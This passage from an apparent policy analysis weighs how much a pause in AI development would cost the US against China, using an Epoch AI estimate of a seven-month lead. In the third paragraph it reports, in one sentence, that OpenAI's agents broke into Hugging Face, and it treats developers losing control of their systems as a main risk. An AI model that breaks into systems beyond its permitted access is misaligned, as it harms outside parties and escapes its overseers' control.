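These cases suggest that how much a country loses by pausing depends on the size of its lead and on what its rival could do with it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If so, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would shorten the American lead by at most a fourteenth, even if every American company joined in. A year's pause would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

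Chinese developers might not keep up their pace during an American pause, because they learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models. If half of China's progress came from these sources, a one-year pause would gain Chinese developers only about six months. Nobody knows the real share, and it would probably shrink as they caught up and had less to copy.

The case for speed also depends on the kind of danger. A faster American lab may protect the country against foreign hackers, as Bessent says, but it can't protect the country against the lab's own accidents. OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the main risk is that developers lose control of their systems, a country that slows down at least avoids causing the disaster itself. A disaster that begins abroad could still harm it, so it still has a reason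 to seek an agreement.
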